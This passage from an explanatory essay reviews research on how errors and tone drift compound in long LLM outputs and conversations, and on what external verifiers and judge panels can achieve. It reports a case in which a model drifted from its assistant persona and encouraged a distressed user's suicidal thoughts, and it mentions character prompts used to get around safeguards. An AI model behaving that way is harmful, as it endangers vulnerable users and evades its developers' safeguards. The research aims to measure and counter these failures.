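Sinha and colleagues used a much simpler task to measure how past mistakes affect later ones. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except two with 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn, even without writing out their working. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

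To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When they made every earlier total correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with this corrected history. The more wrong totals the researchers then inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the larger models. Inheriting a wrong total did not itself lower the score, which depended only on whether the new total followed from the previous one. The drop therefore came from new mistakes that the wrong history led the models to make.

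Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. After a long list of wrong sums, the model is more likely to produce another wrong sum. A model may pick up a change of tone from its own replies in a similar way.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that the software removed the thinking text of earlier turns, and the models' new thinking text did not refer back to their old answers. Another is that reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for right answers instead of likely continuations. Prompting Gemma 3 models to work step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

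A wrapper can also reduce self-conditioning by deleting old turns. Accuracy improved when the context held only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, which depends only on the previous total, but would not work for a novel. Asking the models to recheck their totals on each turn had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

Errors also carry over in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies the turns that models get wrong in long data-analysis sessions. Problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of these turns for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group of these problems was "cascade errors", in which a wrong intermediate result affects later analysis.

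Removing a mistake from the context can do harm if an agent has already acted on it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused 319 tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value, for instance in a weekly plan, and then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured what share of the next few entries, often including the wrong one, were right at the end.

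The score was 66% with a note that identified the error and gave the right value, and 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%. The two edits differed in several ways, including who seemed to have written the correct value, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But a visible mistake can evidently be useful, since it may be the only sign that something needs fixing.

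### Exposure bias

During pretraining, the context always consists of real text, even after the model has given the right token a low probability. When the model generates text, the context contains its own tokens, including wrong ones. Training only on other people's text gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, and the resulting weakness is called exposure bias. Arbuzov and colleagues credit Bengio and colleagues (2015) with formalising the problem.

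The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a commenter named Razied, who explains LeCun's argument. According to Razied, GPT-4 predicts well when its context resembles human writing, but each token it samples makes the context slightly less like human writing.

This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that the error rate is fixed or that errors are independent. But a text can differ from the training data without being false. Human writing also contains many mistakes followed by corrections, so even pretraining can teach a model something about recovering from errors.

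Reinforcement learning reduces exposure bias more directly. The model writes complete responses, and training rewards the good ones, which can include responses that make a mistake and then correct it. Sinha and colleagues note that Ranzato and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2015. Many current models receive a lot of this training, so they probably handle their own errors better than results from models without it suggest.

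### Does the error rate rise with length?

If the risk of a first error rises as a text gets longer, accuracy should fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a test of long structured outputs, offers a way to check this. In one of its tasks, the model receives a list of one-way connections between cities and writes out the only route from one city to another. An answer counts only if the whole route is right. All the models used greedy decoding.

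The medium routes took about 2,000 tokens to write and the longest about 5,800. If the risk per token were constant, accuracy on the longest routes would be the accuracy on the medium routes raised to the power 2.9. The table compares that prediction with the actual scores of four models, all now old.

| Model | Medium routes | Longest routes, predicted | Longest routes, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
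| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3-70B | 90% | 74% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 61% | 24% | 0% |

All four models did worse than a constant error rate predicts, although Gemini's shortfall is small enough to be chance, given only 100 routes of each length. The result depends partly on which route length is used to make the prediction. Based on its score on the shortest routes, which are about 500 tokens long, Gemini should score 70% on the longest ones, well below its actual 81%. The two R1 models also wrote working text before their answers and may sometimes have run out of space.

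A single error makes the route wrong, so self-conditioning can't explain a faster decline here. The risk of that first error must have risen, perhaps because the longer routes came with longer lists of connections to search. Ye and colleagues also split the longest outputs into four parts and tested each part after giving the model correct text for everything before it. The later parts were still less accurate. This agrees with the running-total experiment, in which smaller models became less accurate even with an error-free history.

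### What the random draw contributes

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at every step, sampling at temperature 1 follows LeCun's formula with an error rate of 1%. Greedy decoding would make no errors, so the random draw causes all the compounding. If the errors instead come from positions where the model gives a wrong token nearly all the probability, the draw causes almost none of it.

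The experiments show that errors can accumulate and spread without random sampling. Both snowballing and the decline on long routes appeared under greedy decoding. Sinha and colleagues repeated their basic running-total experiment at temperature 0 and found the same trends.

Serval's ledger is an even clearer case. In a follow-up experiment, also at temperature 0, Serval added 10 to one record number in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the numbers were still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model was counting correctly from a wrong number, so the error persisted entirely because the model conditioned on its own text.

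None of these experiments measures how many errors in ordinary long texts begin with an unlucky draw. The temperature experiments on shorter answers suggest that only a minority do for reasonably capable models. A wrong token in the context affects later tokens the same way whether the program drew it at random or chose it greedily.

A wrapper can interrupt the spread of an error by changing the context. When Serval began each later message with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. But added text can also cause errors. A block of irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs, and so did a list of the codes already seen, which Serval had added to help the model spot repeats. The reminder worked because Serval's program had the correct count. A wrapper for a long report would rarely have the right answer and would need another way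 to find the mistake.

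## Drift of tone and character in long conversations

Unlike Serval's record count, tone has no correct value that a program could put back into the context. A change of tone can be detected only by comparing a model's later replies with its earlier ones.

Drift is a change in the distribution of possible replies, whereas ordinary variation between runs is the spread within that distribution. If 5% of the museum guide's possible first replies contain an exclamation mark, a visitor who gets one of them has seen ordinary variation. If 60% of the possible fortieth replies contain one, the guide has drifted, even if the reply a visitor gets has none. Researchers therefore average over many conversations. They also need a control, because visitors may ask sillier questions as the tour goes on, and a cheerful reply to a silly question isn't necessarily drift.

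### How researchers measure drift

One method is to ask the same probe question at several points in a conversation and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn this comparison into a number with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the lists for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation starts, $A_t$ the answer after turn $t$, and $E$ the embedding, then

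$$\text{drift}_t = 1-\cos\big(E(A_0),\,E(A_t)\big)$$

The result is 0 when the two lists point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. It doesn't show whether the change matters, because an answer that merely mentions something from the conversation also moves away from $A_0$.

A second model can also rate each reply on a scale, for instance from cold to warm. This measures tone more directly, but the ratings depend on which model is the judge.

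Researchers with access to a network's internals can instead look at its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged each model's activations in each role. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average of these characters' activations to those of the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. A reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model's state is. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim a human name or birthplace, so the direction affects behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it.

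### Drift away from the default assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow conversations in which another model played the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with no system prompt. During coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal assistant range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models studied, whichever of three other models played the user.

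This drift can be dangerous. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Much of this movement may be a response to what the user has just written. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This would happen if the latest message largely determined the position, regardless of where the model had been before. A practical question might then bring the model straight back. However, the user's messages also depended on the earlier conversation, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

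Fifteen turns is short for real coding work. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and coding agents. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap was the score after filler minus the score after the real session. In one example, the model said it had no preference when asked after filler, but chose Python after the real session.

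The researchers tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns, and the gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly after that, so it looks more like an early change of manner than a gradual drift. Coding agents summarise the context when it becomes too long, but this didn't reset the shift. The gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points over 169 such summaries.

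The size of the shift is much less certain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across the sessions. When Ding and colleagues used five judges, some judges' scores showed a gap in the opposite direction, and the consensus gap was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most.

It is also debatable whether naming a favourite programming language is a fault. A clearer fault appeared when the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four older Anthropic models broke this instruction more often after the real session than after filler. Several models from other companies followed it but wrote much longer replies, at least ten times as long in the most extreme cases.

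### Drift back towards the default

Operators often give a model a character that differs from its default, and such characters can fade. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) wrote system prompts for a sarcastic adviser and a cold, machine-like one. They replayed the same 100 scripts, each containing 100 user messages, with each character and with the model's default style, so different questions couldn't explain a difference between characters.

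A judge model, calibrated with human ratings, scored 90,000 replies on 7-point scales. The table shows the average distance from the default style. This distance combines the scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic character, and the scores for empathy and human-likeness for the cold character.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
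|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini lost almost none. All three models became warmer in the cold role, though each stayed at least 70% as far from its default as it was at the start. The judge agreed only moderately with people on human-likeness, so that part of the cold score is the least reliable.

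The software handled long conversations with a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest messages. The models' early in-character replies may therefore have been missing from their input, and the results might have been different with the full history.

A similar fading occurs when a model plays a person. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models, which did not see the instructions, rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Changes of subject may account for some of the fall, since the experiment had no matched conversation with a default character for comparison.

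### Attractor states

When two models talk to each other long enough, their conversations may settle into a characteristic pattern, which researchers call an attractor state. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of that model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with very few words. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss".

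Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic drift in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Copies of the same model started from similar places in embedding space but ended in a region specific to that model. For each of the eight models compared, the distance between its endpoints and the nearest other model's was greater than the typical spread of its own endpoints. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the supporter and opponent roles.

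They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means that a model ended where it does when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moved the full distance towards its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does with its own copies. The final replies of paired models were on average 24% closer together than the replies each produced with its own copy, so the models kept most of their differences.

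### Which causes fit the evidence

A common explanation for this drift is that the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the network's attention. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive 10% of it once the context reached 2,000 tokens, and 1% at 20,000. Real attention is uneven, but Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found a similar fading in small open models. Xiang placed the same text after two different prompts and measured how much the network's internal states still differed. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ is between 0.55 and 0.7. Each tenfold increase in $t$ cut the difference by a factor of 3.5 to 5.

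Because the text was the same after both prompts, this measures only the prompt's direct influence. In a real conversation, the prompt also shapes the replies, which stay in the context. If the guide's first ten replies are formal, they may keep the eleventh formal even after the prompt's direct influence has weakened.

Fading attention to the system prompt can't explain all the results, though. The models in the Assistant Axis conversations had no system prompt. In the coding sessions, the filler control was as long as the real session, so the gap between them must come from what the session contained.

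Imitation fits the coding results better. A model may continue the manner of the text it has just read, as with self-conditioning on past mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code caused about twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from OpenAI's Codex CLI. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the original session. All 23 models in the main comparison read a session written by Claude, so some may have picked up Claude's manner. The comparison doesn't show how far each model would drift in a session of its own.

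But imitation should have kept the adviser sarcastic, because its context was full of its own sarcastic replies. It moved towards the default anyway, which suggests that post-training pulls models in that direction. The differences between models are consistent with this. In a separate test with a deliberately harmful character, GPT-4o-mini refused or softened its reply in all 100 attempts, while Gemini, the model that stayed sarcastic, complied every time. This evidence is weak because the test used a single user message and the study included only three models.

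Leins and colleagues suggest that training to please users may add to the pull towards a model's default style. In the 100-turn chats, the user's lines were fixed in advance, so the sarcasm can't have faded because users complained about it. A general preference for agreeable text, learned in training, could still have softened it, but this is hard to distinguish from a pull towards the default style, which is itself agreeable. Either explanation would fit the finding that sarcasm faded more in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

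Models drifted away from their default behaviour in therapy-like conversations, which a pull towards that default can't explain. The direction of drift seems to depend on whether the conversation or the instructions are further from the default.

### Does the random draw cause drift?

None of these persona studies compared the same conversations at different temperatures, so it remains untested how much sampling adds to drift in tone. Reani and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout. Luo and Laban ran their drift comparison at temperature 0 and still found answers moving away from the starting point, so drift doesn't require deliberate random sampling.

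There is also reason to doubt that sampling is the main cause. Random draws alone should make some conversations warmer and others colder, and these differences should largely cancel out in an average over 100 conversations, but the experiments found average shifts in a consistent direction. In Ko and Geiping's debates, selected models also ended in similar regions with three different random seeds. Sampling could still determine when a particular conversation changes course, for example by producing one chatty reply that later replies imitate.

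The closest temperature experiment measured task success rather than tone. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), researchers gave models tasks either in one message or in pieces over several turns. They ran each task repeatedly and measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the complete task came in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the task came in pieces, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.0. Some of that variation came from the simulated user that supplied the pieces, which ran at temperature 1. With both the user and the model at temperature 0, a gap of about 30 points remained.

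When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, it can end up alternating between two versions, such as "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling tends to delay or prevent such loops. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), raising the temperature made GPT-4o-mini's successive versions differ more, but the two-step cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. Rewriting a sentence is a much narrower task than holding a conversation, so these results are only weak evidence about how tone drifts in long conversations.

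### Reminders and other repairs from outside

The simplest external way to counter drift is to repeat the instructions during the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of message in 1,200 conversations: a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, the full character description, and a new instruction about the specific behaviour that had drifted. A separate model wrote the new instruction, in two to four sentences, after comparing recent ratings with those from the start of the conversation.

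With fixed timing, the software sent a message after turns 8, 16 and 24. With adaptive timing, it sent one whenever the symptom score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. The third column shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8, compared with no intervention.

| Message | Timing | Decline slowed by | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −21.0 |
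| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% | −15.5 |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 27% | −15.2 |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% | −13.2 |
| Full description | Adaptive | 38% | −12.9 |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 87% | −6.9 |

The 87% figure leaves out the early decline, which happened before any message could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the median decline by about two thirds. The scoring also favored them, because the monitoring model wrote them to correct the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. The method may work less well for character traits that nobody has thought to measure.

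Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it usually used at least as many messages as the fixed schedule's three. An operator who wants only a generic reminder can therefore probably send it at regular intervals without monitoring.

The effect of each message was brief. When the software sent the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a message and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early decline. The software removed each message from the context after one reply, so leaving it there might have helped for longer.

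Ding and colleagues tested a single insertion of about 78 tokens, called the A-anchor. It states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrates a one-line command, with a scripted acknowledgement after each part. The anchor raised nearly all models close to the top of the judge's scale, and the researchers detected no fading over the stretches they tested. However, a model that has just read that it has no preferences has almost been told how to answer a question about its favourite language, which makes the high scores less impressive. On four other output formats, the anchor improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a message with the same structure and no mention of the assistant's character did equally well. On the judge's questions, restating the instructions also worked as well as the anchor.

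When two models talk to each other, clearer labels on their messages can help keep each model in its own role. Luo and Laban changed only how the software presented the history, marking each message as the model's own or its partner's. Human annotators found that one model took on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations without this change, depending on the pair, and in none with it. The effect on gradual drift was smaller and varied between models and questions.

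Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. In an investment simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to its goal until the system prompt included an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with the same change.

Other wrappers have improved performance on multi-turn tasks, though their effect on tone is unknown. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested a program that repeats all of the user's earlier messages at every turn. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it scored when given the complete task in one message. *ERGO* (2025) reset the context when the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out, which reduced unreliability by 35%.

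Steering the activations directly can also limit drift. Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move from the assistant end of the axis, a method they call activation capping. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to get around the model's safeguards, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Xiang's method of boosting attention to the prompt produced only a modest trend towards better adherence in conversations. Both methods leave the weights unchanged but alter calculations inside the network, so neither is a wrapper. An operator can use them with an open-weight model, but not with a commercial model that only accepts and returns text.

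## What an external check can achieve in principle

A wrapper can intervene in six ways. Some need only the model's input and output text, while others need token probabilities or outside evidence. The table gives an example of each for the museum guide.

| Intervention | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | Add a leaflet about the bridge to the prompt | Text access, and outside evidence if the new text is to supply facts |
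| Restrict the tokens | Allow only digits where a year should come | Access to the token probabilities before each draw |
| Choose among drafts | Ask five times and return the most common date | Text only |
| Reject and retry | Discard any reply of more than two sentences and ask again | Text only for this rule, outside evidence to check a date |
| Edit | Replace 1930 with the leaflet's 1932 | Text only for format, outside evidence for facts |
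| Abstain | Reply "I'm not sure" when five drafts disagree | Text only |

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), makes a similar distinction. Token-by-token methods generally need the model's logits or probabilities, while methods that work on whole drafts can treat the model as a black box. Text access alone can be enough for a working wrapper. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a wrapper for an on-device model that samples several answers from the model and abstains when they disagree.

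### The arithmetic of rejection

Suppose a model's drafts are right with probability $p$. A verifier accepts a right draft with probability $v$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Coverage is then $pv+(1-p)f$, and the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{(1-p)f}{pv+(1-p)f}$$

If 20% of a model's drafts are wrong, a verifier that passes 20% of the wrong drafts and rejects 10% of the right ones reduces the error rate among accepted answers to about 5%. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so coverage is 76% and 4 of the 76 accepted answers are wrong.

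The same verifier does much worse with a weaker model:

| Right drafts | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 5% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 1% | 21% | 96% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is right by $v/f$, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 22. If the model is right 1% of the time, the verifier can pass at most about one in 2,100 wrong drafts for 95% of accepted answers to be right. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a similar example from computer security, in which a checker passes only 1% of wrong conclusions. If 1% of the proposed conclusions are right, fewer than half of those the checker accepts are right.

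The rates $v$ and $f$ also depend on the model that writes the drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines short programs that 17 models wrote for a benchmark with a limited set of tests. Among the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A better model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so an operator who upgrades the model should measure $v$ and $f$ again.

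A proof checker such as Lean is the exception, because it should never accept an invalid proof. With $f=0$, no accepted proof is wrong, however bad the model is. But Lean only checks the formal statement it is given, so someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended claim.

### Retrying until a draft passes

One can recover the lost coverage by generating drafts until the verifier accepts one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes $1/(pv+(1-p)f)$ drafts on average, or about 1.3 in the first example. Coverage rises to 100%, but the share of wrong answers stays at 5% because the verifier and the odds are the same for every new draft.

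This assumes that the model has the same 80% chance of being right on every question. Real models are much less accurate on some questions than on others, and retrying then makes the error rate worse. In all three rows below, 80% of first drafts are right, and the verifier judges each new draft independently with the same error rates.

| How often the model is right | Wrong among accepted, one draft | Wrong among accepted, unlimited retries |
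|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every question | 5% | 5% |
| 95% on three quarters of questions, 35% on the rest | 5% | 8% |
| Always on four fifths of questions, never on the rest | 5% | 20% |

The last row covers stable errors. With a single draft, the verifier withholds most of the wrong answers. With unlimited retries, the model repeats each wrong answer until the verifier mistakenly accepts it, and the operator ends up with as many errors as without a verifier. If the verifier instead gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, some questions will never get an accepted answer.

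An answer that passes only after several failures is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that passes at once. In the middle row, 5% of the answers accepted on the first draft are wrong, compared with 29% of those accepted on the fifth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the proportion of false positives in mathematics problems also rose with the number of attempts needed. Limiting retries is a reasonable compromise. Allowing two drafts and then abstaining would give the middle row 91% coverage, with 6.5% of accepted answers wrong.

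Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this trade-off on programming problems by giving a point for each correct program and subtracting a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. With a heavy enough penalty it could be zero, so the weak model was better left unused. They also point out that retrying can't raise a weak model's accuracy above that of its accepted answers, so it can't match a stronger model whose first drafts are more accurate than that.

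### The optimistic result

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a wrapper can make the error rate arbitrarily low. The theorems cover tasks with a fixed input and a mechanical test of correctness, such as finding the seventh word of a sentence.

The wrapper runs the same prompt $N$ times, each time in a fresh context. If each run is right with probability $p$, the chance that all of them are wrong is $(1-p)^N$. With $p=0.33$ and ten runs, that chance is about 2%.

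Then a judge model decides whether each draft is correct. The drafts it accepts go to a further $K$ votes, and the wrapper picks at random from those that win a majority. If each vote wrongly accepts with probability $f$ below one half, the chance that a majority does so is at most

$$e^{-2K(1/2-f)^2}$$

which falls exponentially as $K$ grows. Suppose the judge is right three quarters of the time and the model is right in 33% of runs. By the paper's formula, the chance that the selected answer is wrong is 18% with one further vote and less than 1% with 17.

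Extra votes make the accepted answers more reliable, whereas extra repetitions reduce only the chance that the wrapper returns nothing. The theorem about repetitions counts any accepted answer as a success, even a wrong one, so a judge that accepted everything would have a failure rate of zero.

The guarantee depends first on $p$ being above zero for the given question, and in practice well above zero. If the model gives the right answer in 3% of runs, it takes 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

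The runs must also be independent. Repeated random draws on a single question can reasonably be treated this way, but the assumption is easy to misapply to a whole set of questions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that two runs with different random seeds both fail with probability $e^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. With a 20% chance of error on every question, that gives 4%. But if the model is always wrong on a fifth of the questions and always right on the rest, both runs fail 20% of the time, whatever the seeds. In a real case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time, but the actual figure was 61%.

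Repeated sampling can work very well when a task breaks into easy steps and the model rarely repeats the same error on a step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system that voted on every step completed a 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

The judges' votes must also be independent, which is the weakest assumption. Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their formulas on three word-finding tasks with Qwen3-4B, a small model that was right in 33% to 59% of runs. The results closely matched the predictions over 10,000 trials per task. But the judge was simulated by a program that took the correct verdict and flipped it at random 25% of the time. This made its votes independent by construction, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real judges make independent mistakes.

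### Shared blind spots

Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong drafts pass every judge, perhaps because they repeat an error that all the judges learned in training. If 20% of drafts are wrong, these make up 2% of all drafts, and adding more votes will not catch them.

The table shows the share of all drafts that are wrong but that a majority of judges pass. It uses the earlier verifier, which passes 20% of wrong drafts and 90% of right ones. In the right-hand column, the judges still pass 20% of wrong drafts on average, but half of those passes come from their shared blind spot.

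| Votes per draft | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.0% |

With one vote, the two cases look identical, so measuring a judge's average error rate wouldn't reveal the problem. With unlimited votes, the judges accept every right draft and the 2% in the blind spot, so about 2.4% of accepted answers are wrong.

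A majority vote can accept a wrong draft that fools only some of the judges. Iyengar gives each draft its own probability of being accepted by a single vote and shows that, with enough votes, the majority accepts any draft whose probability is above one half. If a wrong draft fools 60% of judges, a single vote accepts it 60% of the time and a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time. Extra votes lower the precision of the accepted answers whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong drafts by a larger factor than that of right drafts.

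Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges, and going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, the same change reduced that rate by a quarter.

One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of votes is

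$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel of such judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

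More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to the panel raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so the effective number of votes does not measure accuracy.

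Models share mistakes when writing answers as well as when judging them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. A second language model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests. A calculator or a museum's records have errors too, but there is little reason to expect those errors to coincide with the model's.

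### What choosing among drafts cannot add

Even a perfect verifier can only pick from what the model writes. If none of five drafts contains the right date, it can only reject all five. Drawing more drafts may not help under top-p or top-k sampling, because a right answer that begins with a removed token can't appear.

If a model gave every date the same probability of being Adam Kalai's birthday, a perfect verifier would find the right one after 365 drafts on average. But all the knowledge of the date would come from the verifier, and anyone who had such a verifier could probably have looked up the date without the model.

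Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this dependence on the model precise for wrappers that score drafts and choose among them. In the simplest case, let $C$ be 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the best answer, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's average squared error. They prove that for any method of choosing, there are cases in which the result falls short of the best answer by at least

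$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the model produces the best answer once in 100 drafts and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. This is a worst case, and the shortfall will be smaller on many real tasks. But it shows why an imperfect scorer reduces answer quality more when good answers are rare.

Huang and colleagues also prove that always choosing the highest-scoring draft can give worse results as the number of drafts grows. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is a wrong answer that gets the top score. Such a draft appears in about 1% of batches of ten but 63% of batches of 1,000, and it is chosen whenever it appears. A small trial may not reveal this problem. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) shows that it is generally impossible to predict how well such methods will do with many drafts based on their results with few.

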